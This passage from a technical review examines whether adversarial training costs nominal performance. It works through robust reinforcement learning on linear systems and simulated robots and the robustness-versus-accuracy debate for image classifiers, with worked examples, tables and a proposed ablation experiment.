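However, direct counts of failed runs do not support this explanation. When Nakanishi and colleagues used a full-strength adversary while the agent gathered data, 3 of 8 seeds ended in local optima, compared with 2 of 8 in most other configurations. Learning was stable with all eight seeds when the researchers started with a nearly random adversary and gradually made it more harmful. In the tests of AD-RRL, M2TD3, another robust method, remained stuck in a poor policy on Hopper even with twice the data.

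Wu and colleagues removed parts of their method, RACER, to separate two other effects. The part that restrains the adversary near failure mainly sped up early learning and improved exploration, while the penalty on disagreement between the two value networks mainly reduced variation between runs. Removing both did more harm than removing either alone. These tests measured robust performance, but faster exploration and steadier training could each reduce r in a nominal test too.

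Of these explanations, wider exploration has the most support, though none of the evidence isolates its effect on nominal reward. If this explanation is right, the adversary helps mainly because ordinary training explores too little, and a better exploration method might give the same gain without an adversary.

### A system with a known optimum

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied adversarial training on linear systems, for which c can be computed exactly. Their main example is

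x(t+1) = 2.7x(t) − 0.45u(t) − 0.15w(t)

with a cost of x² + u² − 2.0736w² per step. The controller u = −Kx minimises this cost and the adversary w = −Lx maximises it. The last term is the adversary's penalty for using energy, as in the H-infinity game. At the equilibrium, K = −5.50 and L = 0.88.

With no adversary and random noise of variance 1, a gain K has an average cost of (1 + K²)/(1 − (2.7 + 0.45K)²). The table applies this formula to four gains. Its last column gives the H-infinity norm divided by the limit that the adversary's penalty implies, so a value below 1 means the gain meets the limit.

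| Gain K | Role | Nominal cost | Above the optimum | H-infinity norm / limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5.20 | LQR, the nominal optimum | 32.2 | 0 | 0.86 |
| −5.50 | Equilibrium of the game | 32.9 | 2.1% | 0.75 |
| −4.60 | First starting point | 36.7 | 14% | 1.33 |
| −6.60 | Second starting point | 48.1 | 49% | 0.95 |

With training complete, robustness lowers nominal performance by 2.1 percent in this system. If a nominal designer stopped training at −4.60, the equilibrium controller would outperform this baseline by 10 percent. If a robust designer stopped at −6.60, the robust design would seem to lose 49 percent. Incomplete training could thus produce an apparent gain or loss several times larger than the true loss.

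Zhang and colleagues used the two starting points to show how alternating training can fail altogether. A gain of K = −4.60 stabilises the system without an adversary but doesn't meet the H-infinity limit. With K fixed, the adversary can raise its payoff without bound by increasing L towards 2.47, where the loop becomes unstable. The adversary therefore has no best response, and its gradient steps lead to instability.

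When the controller starts from a gain of −6.60, which does meet the limit, the adversary's best response is L = −2.56. The controller then trains against this fixed adversary, whose energy penalty grows with the state and counts in the controller's favour. By weakening its gain towards −2.92, the controller can make the penalty exceed its own costs by any amount. Letting the state grow then improves the objective, and training moves to gains that cannot stabilise the system even without an adversary. This second failure depends on the energy penalty, so it would not occur in the same form in Pinto and colleagues' method, which only caps the adversary's force.

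To avoid both failures, Zhang and colleagues use two nested loops. The adversary trains until it reaches its best response, the controller takes one small step, and the adversary trains again. The controller's steps are the natural-gradient updates described earlier, so they converge to the equilibrium and keep the system stable if the first gain meets the H-infinity limit. If it doesn't, small trial changes to the gain can first lower its H-infinity norm until it does. After this adjustment, training that began at −4.60 converged to the equilibrium even when the players took single steps in turn. Other schedules without a proof of convergence worked in many simulations, but some failed even from a suitable starting point.

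### When training causes the loss

Games between neural networks can have similar problems even if neither player drives the system unstable. Kamalaruban and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses a number θ to maximise θ²ω² − θω, and the adversary chooses ω to minimise it. The agent can guarantee a reward of 0 by choosing θ = 0. If both start at 1, where the reward is also 0, and follow their gradients in small steps, they end near θ = 1.37 and ω = 0.37. The reward there is −0.25, and both gradients are zero, so ordinary updates stop. Random noise can move the players away from such points. In their experiments with simulated robots, training with noise succeeded on the inverted pendulum, where earlier gradient methods had failed. Lower reward on that task may therefore be due more to the training method than to robustness itself.

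Alternating training can also make an agent forget what it learned earlier. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) compares three ways to train agents that steer wind turbines while adversaries falsify their sensor readings. With the "arms race" method, nominal performance, measured without an adversary, fell sharply and was lowest at the fourth iteration. Agents trained with a second method, SSP, lost their nominal performance after the eighth iteration. With the third, self-play, nominal performance held up. On the same task, the size of the loss therefore depended on the training method and on when training stopped.

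Training can collapse if its parts make different assumptions about the adversary. In the method from *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024), the estimates of future reward and the policy updates both assume an adversary. Leaving the adversary out of one part of training changed performance little on Hopper and Walker2d but caused a collapse on Ant, where the estimates of future reward kept falling until the agent could no longer learn. The paper suggests that Ant suffered more because of its larger observations and the size of the attacks used in its training.

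An adversary that is too strong can lower nominal reward without making the agent more robust. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* argues that, in systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable policy. The adversary then biases the training data towards failures and may reduce robustness. Comparing nominal and worst-case reward can reveal such cases. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests on Ant, the WocaR agent scored below ordinary PPO both with and without an attack, so inexact training is a more likely cause of its nominal loss than a trade-off with robustness.

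The size of the network may matter as well. A small network might be unable to represent both efficient movement and recovery from attacks, in which case even perfect training would leave a loss that a larger network could avoid. Pinto and colleagues used policy networks with two layers of 64 units but did not compare different sizes. When Henderson and colleagues replaced PPO's two layers of 64 units with layers of 400 and 300 on Hopper, the mean reward fell from 2790 to 61. By their measure, the updates changed the larger network's policy about 33 times as much, so a fair comparison would have to retune the training settings for each size.

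### Reward-preserving attacks

Nominal reward sometimes falls because of the objective itself. An agent that prepares for the worst case in every state may avoid any route where an attack could do serious harm, even if attacks there are unlikely. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced a less conservative "soft-robust" objective alongside the worst-case one. Agents trained with either objective outperformed non-robust agents on nine tasks with altered environments.

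Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit how much damage an attack may do in each state. In their example, a robot must cross a narrow bridge. It can recover from a large observation error in an open field, but the same error on the bridge makes it fall. An attack budget that is harmless in one place can therefore make the task impossible in another.

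For each state and action, let Q₀ be the best achievable return without an attack and Q₁ the best achievable return under the worst attack in the original budget. An attack is *α-reward-preserving* if an agent that adapts to it can still achieve at least

Q₁ + α(Q₀ − Q₁)

If Q₀ is 100 and Q₁ is 20, an attack with α = 0.6 must leave the agent able to earn a return of at least 68. At α = 0 the adversary can use its whole budget, and at α = 1 it cannot reduce the achievable return at all. The limit applies to what an agent could earn after adapting, so one that hasn't yet adapted may earn much less.

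The value of α also affects how cautious the best policy is. Ignoring a correction term, the agent should switch to a safer action if the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in nominal return. For example, a detour that lowers nominal return by 1 and raises worst-case return by 9 is worthwhile for any α below 0.9. In a small grid world with a large budget, ordinary worst-case planning avoided the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, the planner reached the goal while still allowing for errors in the model.

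With neural networks, Schott and colleagues cannot compute these returns exactly, so they train a network to estimate the agent's return at different attack sizes. They take the direction of each attack from an existing method. The algorithm sets a limit on attack size by choosing the largest of 40 candidates that still preserves the required return. It then draws the actual size at random from a distribution weighted heavily towards small attacks. The size has a 99 percent chance of being at or below the limit and averages only about a fifth of it.

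The experiments covered only HalfCheetah and only attacks on observations. Each SAC agent trained for 20 million steps without an adversary and then for 30 million under attack, with three seeds per setting. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well at all the attack sizes tested, and 0.6 gave the best results. Agents trained with a fixed attack size did well mainly at that size. Agents trained with sizes drawn uniformly from a range coped with more kinds of attack, but the α = 0.6 agent outperformed them with and without an attack.

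Schott and colleagues argue that intermediate values of α succeed because agents are harder to train at either extreme. With a low α, attacks in critical states leave the agent too little reward to learn from, and with a high α, the attacks are too weak for the agent to learn much from them. But α also changes the objective, since a higher value gives more weight to nominal performance. Even perfectly trained agents would therefore tend to have higher nominal reward at α = 0.6 than at α = 0.

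The comparison with the uniformly trained agents is more informative. If one agent does better than another at every attack size, it also does better on average over those sizes. The uniformly trained agents were trained to do well on roughly that average, so they probably fell short of what their objective allowed. If so, part of their nominal loss was r, and adapting the attacks to each state avoided it. Three seeds on one task are weak evidence for this, and the comparison does not show that adversarial training improves on the best nominal agent.

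### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would start with linear systems, where researchers can compute b, c and r exactly and check that their tests identify each one correctly. It would then move to Hopper and HalfCheetah, since the same robust methods often gained on the first and lost on the second. Each variant would have the same learning algorithm, the same tuning effort and the same total number of environment steps, including those that train the adversary. Researchers would measure nominal reward and reward against newly trained adversaries, and change one thing at a time:

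| Possible cause | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard examples | Start ordinary training episodes in states recorded under attack, with no further disturbance | The nominal gain remains |
| Wider exploration | Replace the adversary with random disturbances of the same size | The nominal gain remains |
| Smoother policies | Remove the adversary and add a penalty that makes actions equally smooth | The nominal gain remains |
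| Escape from local optima | Count failed runs and compare the successful ones separately | Fewer runs fail, but successful runs earn no more |
| Over-strong adversary | Raise the budget gradually to the same final level | The nominal loss shrinks and robustness does not fall |
| Unstable updates | Let the adversary train fully before each small step by the agent | The nominal loss and the variation between runs shrink |
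| Limited capacity | Enlarge the networks of both agents and retune them | The nominal loss shrinks |
| True cost of robustness | Begin adversarial training from the best nominal agent | Nominal reward falls as worst-case reward rises, whatever the training method |

The number of seeds determines which of these effects the experiment could detect. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose this number from the acceptable error rates. For a t-test at the 5 percent level, about 17 seeds per variant give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between runs. Five seeds give the same chance only if the difference is about two standard deviations. These figures assume normally distributed rewards, which is doubtful when some runs succeed and others fail completely, so researchers should plan for more seeds and publish the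 result of every run. They should also choose all settings on one set of seeds and make the final comparison on another.

If a gain remains, the last step is to keep improving the baseline by training longer and using stronger algorithms such as SAC. The gain should disappear as b approaches zero.

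## The dispute over robustness and accuracy in image classifiers

An image classifier makes a single decision about each input, so its errors can't build up over time as they do in a control loop. An attack on it resembles the corrupted observations in earlier sections, since the adversary changes the classifier's input but not the correct answer. Researchers usually cap the change to each pixel, and this limit is called an ℓ∞ budget. For small colour images the cap is commonly 8/255 of the pixel range, about 3 percent, which people barely notice.

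Adversarial training on images altered in this way raises robust accuracy but usually lowers standard accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether the data make this loss unavoidable or better training could remove it. The nominal optimum is the *Bayes classifier*, which gives every input its most probable label. The dispute is mostly about premise 4, which concerns whether some classifier could be best on both measures.

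### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a simple example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to argue that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

A single weak feature is almost useless for classification, but the average of many can be highly accurate. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87 percent of the time. An adversary who can change each feature by 2η = 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03y, so that the average almost always has the wrong sign. The change is tiny compared with each feature's random variation, and far too small to reverse the strong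 feature.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 and a standard accuracy of 99 percent, the limit is 0.95 × 0.01/0.05 = 19 percent. An attack makes the weak features contradict the strong one, as they already do in the 5 percent of unaltered inputs where the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these unaltered inputs, so it must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of them. Attacked inputs whose strong feature is correct look exactly the same, so the classifier follows the weak features just as often there, although the attack has made them wrong. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of these attacked inputs, which make up 95 percent of the total, and a fifth of 95 percent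 is 19 percent.

If the weak features are informative enough to be almost always right together, the possible compromises are:

| When the features disagree, the classifier follows | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The weak features always | 100% | 0% |
| The strong feature one time in five | 99% | 19% |
| The strong feature four times in five | 96% | 76% |
| The strong feature always | 95% | 95% |

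Premise 4 holds, and the most robust classifier has a nominal loss of 5 percentage points. More data or a larger network would not reduce this loss, because the bound applies to every possible classifier.

The conflict depends on the adversary's budget. If η were 0.06 and the adversary could change each feature by only 0.03, the average would keep a mean of 0.03y under attack and still be right 99.87 percent of the time. The example applies to images only if their useful features are weak enough for a permitted attack to reverse them. Tsipras and colleagues looked for such features with linear classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A standard classifier used even features weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one ignored those below a certain strength. Standard training on only the stronger features also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker ones raised standard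 accuracy but lowered robustness.

### Boundary error

An attack can succeed only if the input lies close to the classifier's decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use this to split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = standard error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but the adversary can push across the decision boundary. The equation holds for every classifier and doesn't imply a trade-off, since both error terms could be small at once.

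Their example does have a trade-off. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε, and the adversary can move an input by up to ε. The Bayes classifier has a standard error of zero, but its robust error is 100 percent because the adversary can move any input into a stripe with the opposite label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a standard error and a robust error of 50 percent each.

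Wider stripes change the result. If each stripe has width w, the adversary can fool the Bayes classifier within ε of each edge, so its robust error is 2ε/w. When w exceeds 4ε, this error is below 50 percent, and no other classifier has a lower one. With stripes 10ε wide, the Bayes classifier has a standard accuracy of 100 percent and a robust accuracy of 80 percent, both the best possible. A robust design would choose the same classifier, so the 20-point gap is not a nominal loss.

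Zhang and colleagues built a training method, TRADES, on this split. It minimises the average of

φ(f(x)y) + max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ)

where the sign of f(x) is the predicted label, x′ is any input the adversary can produce from x, and φ is a penalty that grows as its argument becomes more negative. The first term penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises different answers for x and x′. In the example with narrow stripes, a very large λ leads to the Bayes classifier and a very small one to the classifier that always answers "positive".

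### The same conflict in linear regression

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) studies the trade-off when a model predicts a number instead of a label. To see how it arises with one variable, suppose y = x + noise, where x and the noise are independent standard Gaussian variables, and the prediction is ax. If the adversary can shift x by up to ε, the largest squared error is (|y − ax| + ε|a|)². Reducing a from 1 toward 0 makes the prediction less sensitive to the shift but also less accurate.

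| Budget ε | Most robust a | Standard error | Robust error with a = 1 | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.007 | 1.170 | 1.162 |
| 0.5 | 0.517 | 1.233 | 2.048 | 1.758 |

For a small budget ε, the nominal loss is about 0.64ε². As in linear control, the loss is quadratic because the standard error is almost flat around its minimum. Without noise in y, the coefficient a = 1 would be best on both measures for any budget below about 0.8, so the nominal loss would be zero.

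The robust design here shrinks the coefficient, which is also a common way to prevent overfitting. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows a general connection between adversarial training and such shrinkage methods. Shrinkage can therefore help when data are scarce, even though it reduces accuracy when data are unlimited.

### Are image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They measured the smallest distance between images of different classes in four datasets, where distance means the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1:

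| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the budget, so no attack can move two images of different classes to the same point.

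Premise 4 is false if whole classes are at least 2r apart, because a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class then labels every image correctly, both unaltered and after any attack of size up to r. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An attack of size r changes each distance by at most r, so the correct class is still at least as near as any other.

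This proof applies to all the images a class could contain, whereas the measurements cover only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the difference but expect close pairs to be too rare to matter. The example of Tsipras and colleagues shows why a sample isn't enough. In 50,000 draws from that distribution with 10,000 weak features, points with different labels would almost certainly all be more than 4 apart, because random variation alone keeps sampled points far apart in so many dimensions. The attack budget is only 0.06, so the data would easily pass the separation test, yet no classifier with 99 percent accuracy could be more than 19 percent robust.

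Human vision is better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists, since small pixel changes don't alter what people see. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a robust classifier can be fairly accurate, but not that it can match the accuracy of the best standard classifier.

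In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8 percent of unaltered training images and about 93 percent of attacked ones. On new images, it correctly classified 83.5 percent when they were unaltered and 43.5 percent when they were attacked. A network with ordinary training scored 93.8 percent on unaltered new images. The adversarially trained network could thus be both accurate and robust on the images it had trained on, and most of its loss of accuracy appeared only on new ones.

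Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, the smallest loss of standard accuracy among the strongly robust methods fell from 3.5 points to 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, it fell only from 8.3 points to 7.4. Overfitting therefore explains part of the loss.

### Simple classifiers and complex ones

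A robust and accurate classifier might exist but be too complex for the chosen network. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example with n features. Each feature equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise, and the adversary can change each feature by 0.5.

With 40,000 features, the sum has a mean of 800 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of about 200. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum is more than 99.99 percent accurate, but the adversary can move the sum by 20,000. Using fewer features reduces the adversary's influence but also lowers accuracy. Among classifiers that give equal weight to the features they use, the most robust one uses a single feature and is right 51 percent of the time with or without an attack, a loss of nearly 49 points in nominal accuracy. A classifier that first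 rounds every feature to the nearer of −1 and +1 undoes the attack completely, so its accuracy stays above 99.99 percent with or without an attack.

As with the memoryless agent in an earlier section, premise 4 holds for the smaller set of designs and fails for the larger one.

Rounding is easy to add to a classifier, but robustness in Nakkiran's second example requires far more computation. One feature reveals the label, but an attack can erase that information. The remaining features also determine the label, but computing it from them takes exponential time. A standard classifier reads the label from the first feature, while a robust one has to compute it from the others. Nakkiran considers such an extreme case unlikely in nature.

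Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST with TRADES, which allows a test of this explanation. A higher β gives more weight to robustness (it corresponds to a lower λ). Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in percent:

| β | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.26 / 96.60 | 99.58 / 98.10 |
| 3 | 98.96 / 96.66 | 99.57 / 98.54 |
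| 6 | 97.54 / 93.68 | 99.59 / 98.73 |

The larger network became more robust with no visible loss of standard accuracy, while the smaller one lost standard accuracy and eventually robust accuracy too. This fits Nakkiran's account, though MNIST is an easy task and the two networks may have differed in more than capacity.

### Too few examples

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show that adversarial training can reduce standard accuracy even when the set of models contains one with perfect standard and robust accuracy. In their simplest example, the target is a weighted sum of three inputs, with true weights of 1, 0 and some third value. The only training example has inputs [0, 0, 1], so it determines the third weight but not the first two. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit, so it sets the first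 two to zero.

Adversarial training now adds an altered example, [1, 1, 0], with its correct target of 1. The smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½, so the error in the first weight falls from 1 to ½, while the error in the second rises from 0 to ½. If the second input has nine times the variance of the first, the mean squared error on new data rises from 1 to 2.5. If the variances are equal, it falls to 0.5. The added example is correct, but there is too little data to determine all the weights, and fitting the example makes the second weight wrong. One more training example, [0, 1, 0], would be enough to recover all the true weights and reduce the error to zero.

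On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training shrinks as the number of labelled images grows, which they take as a sign that it would disappear with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues found, mainly on MNIST, that adversarial training lowered standard error when there were few images and raised it when there were many. Both results could fit on one curve, with a gain for very small samples, then a loss that later shrinks. Neither study had enough data to show where the curve ends. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses that the amount of training data is important.

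Unlabelled images are a cheap source of extra training data. In *robust self-training*, a classifier trained in the ordinary way labels the extra images, and a second classifier is then trained adversarially on these and the original labelled images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that this method removed most of the trade-off in an artificial regression problem. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression, it achieves the best possible robust error without raising the standard error. On CIFAR-10, it lowered both errors compared with ordinary adversarial training for every number of labelled images they tried.

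Comparing the robust classifier with a standard classifier trained without the extra images would violate premise 2, because the robust classifier would have more information. Measuring the nominal loss would require training both on the same labelled and unlabelled images.

### When adversarial training raised standard accuracy

With small training sets, Tsipras and colleagues found gains over a baseline that was far from the nominal optimum. With so few images of digits, an ordinary classifier fits accidental patterns, and requiring the same answer for slightly altered images removes some of these patterns. Controllers designed from only 50 or 100 sampled disturbances benefited from a little robustness in the same way.

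Training on attacked images also improved accuracy on ImageNet, a large, standard set of photographs. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which trains on both unaltered and attacked images. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals by their mean and variance. These statistics differ between the two kinds of image, so AdvProp gives attacked images their own normalisation layers. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of the network EfficientNet-B7 by 0.7 percentage points, and a larger network reached 85.5 percent. Larger networks benefited more, which fits Xie and colleagues' explanation that attacked images prevent overfitting.

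Xie and colleagues' AdvProp uses an adversary in training to improve nominal performance, so it is not evidence that a robust classifier can avoid a nominal loss. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains that AdvProp drops the separate layers at test time and aims for higher accuracy on unaltered images, whereas ordinary adversarial training usually sacrifices some of that accuracy. The baseline was below the nominal optimum, so premise 1 failed and accuracy could improve.

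AdvProp also needs much more computation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that accuracy dropped severely when AdvProp was limited to the same amount of computation as the baseline, and proposes a faster version meant to keep the benefit. Part of the original gain may therefore come from longer training, as in some of the experiments with agents.

### The loss in recent results

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, report accuracy for the same network before and after adversarial training, so the change in standard accuracy estimates the nominal loss. They test ViT-B, a transformer with 85 million parameters, against AutoAttack, a widely used combination of several attacks, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. Before adversarial training, robust accuracy was zero on all three datasets, which include CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, collections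 of small photographs in 100 and 200 classes respectively.

| Dataset | Standard accuracy before | Standard accuracy after | Loss in points | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.26% | 85.04% | 11.2 | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.10% | 64.14% | 22.0 | 22.58% |
| TinyImageNet | 80.94% | 58.82% | 22.1 | 14.92% |

The gap between the robust network's standard accuracy and its robust accuracy is larger, at 44 points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and 42 on CIFAR-100. As the example with wide stripes showed, such a gap can exist without any loss of nominal accuracy.

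The robust network classifies more images correctly overall than the standard one only if the adversary attacks more than 21 percent of images on CIFAR-10, 49 percent on CIFAR-100 and 60 percent on TinyImageNet. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will rarely encounter an altered street sign. Because the robust network loses so much accuracy on unaltered images, the car's designer might reasonably prefer the standard network unless errors under attack are much more harmful than other errors.

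Some of the accuracy loss comes from the training method. When Wang, Ding and Wang used TRADES instead of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 85.04 to 86.24 percent and robust accuracy from 41.16 to 41.38 percent, so the plain method had not reached the Pareto frontier. A third objective, MART, gave 75.91 percent standard accuracy and 44.73 percent robust accuracy, about 10 points lower and 3 points higher than TRADES.

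Two other recent papers also trace the cause to training. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that attacks changed a robust network's output scores less for images it misclassified under attack than for those it still classified correctly. They conclude that training suppresses the network's response to the misclassified images too much. Their method, RPAT, encourages the response to change gradually with the size of the attack.

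Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, varied the strength of training attacks on images close to the decision boundary. This hardly affected robust accuracy, but a suitable strength raised standard accuracy. Their method uses weaker attacks on these images and adds a further penalty. With a medium-sized network and the same kind of attack and budget, the results were:

| Method | CIFAR-10, standard / robust | CIFAR-100, standard / robust |
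|---|---|---|
| RPAT (2025) | 82.27% / 50.75% | 56.43% / 27.63% |
| Robust Alignment (2026) | 82.76% / 51.65% | 56.92% / 28.08% |

Both measures improved, so the older method was not on the frontier either. But each improved by less than one point, while the losses in the ViT-B tests were between 11 and 22 points. These results show that training causes some of the loss, but not that it causes most of it. All the networks in these tests are small or medium-sized, and the figures are not records for robust accuracy.

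Adversarial training also lowered ViT-B's accuracy on severely corrupted but unattacked CIFAR-10 images, from 77.0 percent to 69.6 percent. Premise 3 fails in this test, as it did for controllers facing correlated noise, but here the robust design still did worse. AdvProp, by contrast, raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images by 6.5 points.

### How far the decision boundary moves

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (October 2026), Morris, Murray and Stinson prove a limit on how much robustness can change the best possible classifier. They compare the Bayes classifier with the classifier with the lowest robust error for a budget ε. They allow any division of the input space into two classes, so network capacity is not a constraint. They measure the difference by *geometric accuracy*, the largest distance by which one classifier's region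 for a class extends beyond the other's, within a bounded part of the input space.

This distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth. The theorem assumes that the probabilities of the two classes vary continuously and cross at a definite rate at the boundary. Morris and colleagues give examples to support the claim that neither the √ε rate nor the ε rate can be improved.

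Geometric accuracy limits how far the percentage of correct answers can fall. Close to the Bayes boundary, both labels are almost equally likely, so moving the boundary slightly has little effect on that percentage. The extra error is at most proportional to the square of the distance the boundary moves, which gives a bound of order ε² for a smooth boundary and ε for one with corners.

For example, suppose 80 percent of inputs belong to a class centred at −1 and 20 percent to a class centred at +1, both Gaussian with variance 1. The most robust boundary lies at 0.693/(1 − ε):

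| Budget ε | Boundary | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 11.21% |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 11.25% |
| 0.2 | 0.866 | 11.42% |

The boundary moves roughly in proportion to the budget ε. Doubling ε raises the nominal loss about fivefold, from 0.04 to 0.21 percentage points. This factor approaches four as ε shrinks.

The theorem doesn't contradict the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved, because the two results rest on different assumptions. The trade-off covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. The strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' example takes only the values −1 and +1, which violates the theorem's continuity assumption. Their budget also shrinks as the number of features grows, while the constants in the new theorem grow with that number. A budget that looks small can therefore be large enough to reverse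 the useful features.

The theorem has a version for finite data, but the number of examples it requires grows at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power 1.5d, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, and a budget of ε = 8/255, the required number has thousands of digits, so this version gives no practical guarantee for images. Limited data may still cause most of the observed loss of accuracy.

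### Classifiers, controllers and agents compared

The four premises apply to all three kinds of design, but the evidence for them differs:

| | Linear controllers | Learning agents | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the nominal optimum known? | Yes, from a Riccati equation | Rarely | No, but it cannot exceed 100% |
| Can one design be best on both measures? | Usually not when the adversary applies forces | Yes, if the adversary cannot confuse states that need different actions | Yes, if the adversary cannot confuse inputs that need different labels |
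| Where does the loss come from? | The problem itself, if the solution is exact | The problem and the training, in unknown shares | Partly from training and limited data; the rest is disputed |

Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, which makes classifier results easier to interpret than those for simulated robots. On CIFAR-10, the standard ViT-B network was at most 3.7 points below the nominal optimum, so no robust network could have beaten it by more than that. The adversarially trained network was 11.2 points below the standard one, and hence between 11.2 and 15.0 points below the optimum. This gap is c + r in the previous section's notation, but the figures don't separate the accuracy lost to robustness itself, c, from the accuracy lost to inexact training, r. HalfCheetah has no such limit on reward, and the best early baseline earned less than half as much as a later algorithm.

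On premise 4, the closest parallel is with agents that receive false observations. At the fork, the adversary could make "left" look like "right", just as Tsipras and colleagues' adversary can make an input look like one from the other class. Li and colleagues assumed that a false observation never calls for a different action, which corresponds to Raghunathan and colleagues' assumption that an attack never changes the correct label. For classifiers, however, this assumption is not enough to ensure robustness without a loss of accuracy, because an attacked image may keep its correct label and still be indistinguishable, in every feature the classifier can use, from an unaltered image of another class.

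The analogy with linear control is weaker. Lee and colleagues also train against an adversary with a budget, but their adversary moves the system, and stronger feedback reduces the effect but requires more control effort. A classifier has no comparable effort to increase. The H-infinity gain also differs from the LQR gain mainly because the effect of a steady push accumulates over time, and this has no counterpart in image classification, where an attack on one image doesn't affect the next.

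The role of data also differs. An LQR designer starts from a known model, and an agent usually trains and is tested in the same simulator, where it can gather as much experience as time allows. A classifier learns from a fixed set of images and must then label new ones. Its nominal loss can therefore come from failing to generalise, even if the network was large enough and was trained perfectly on the available images. The nearest equivalent in control is a controller designed from samples of past disturbances, but its designer still knew the system's dynamics and had to learn only the noise.
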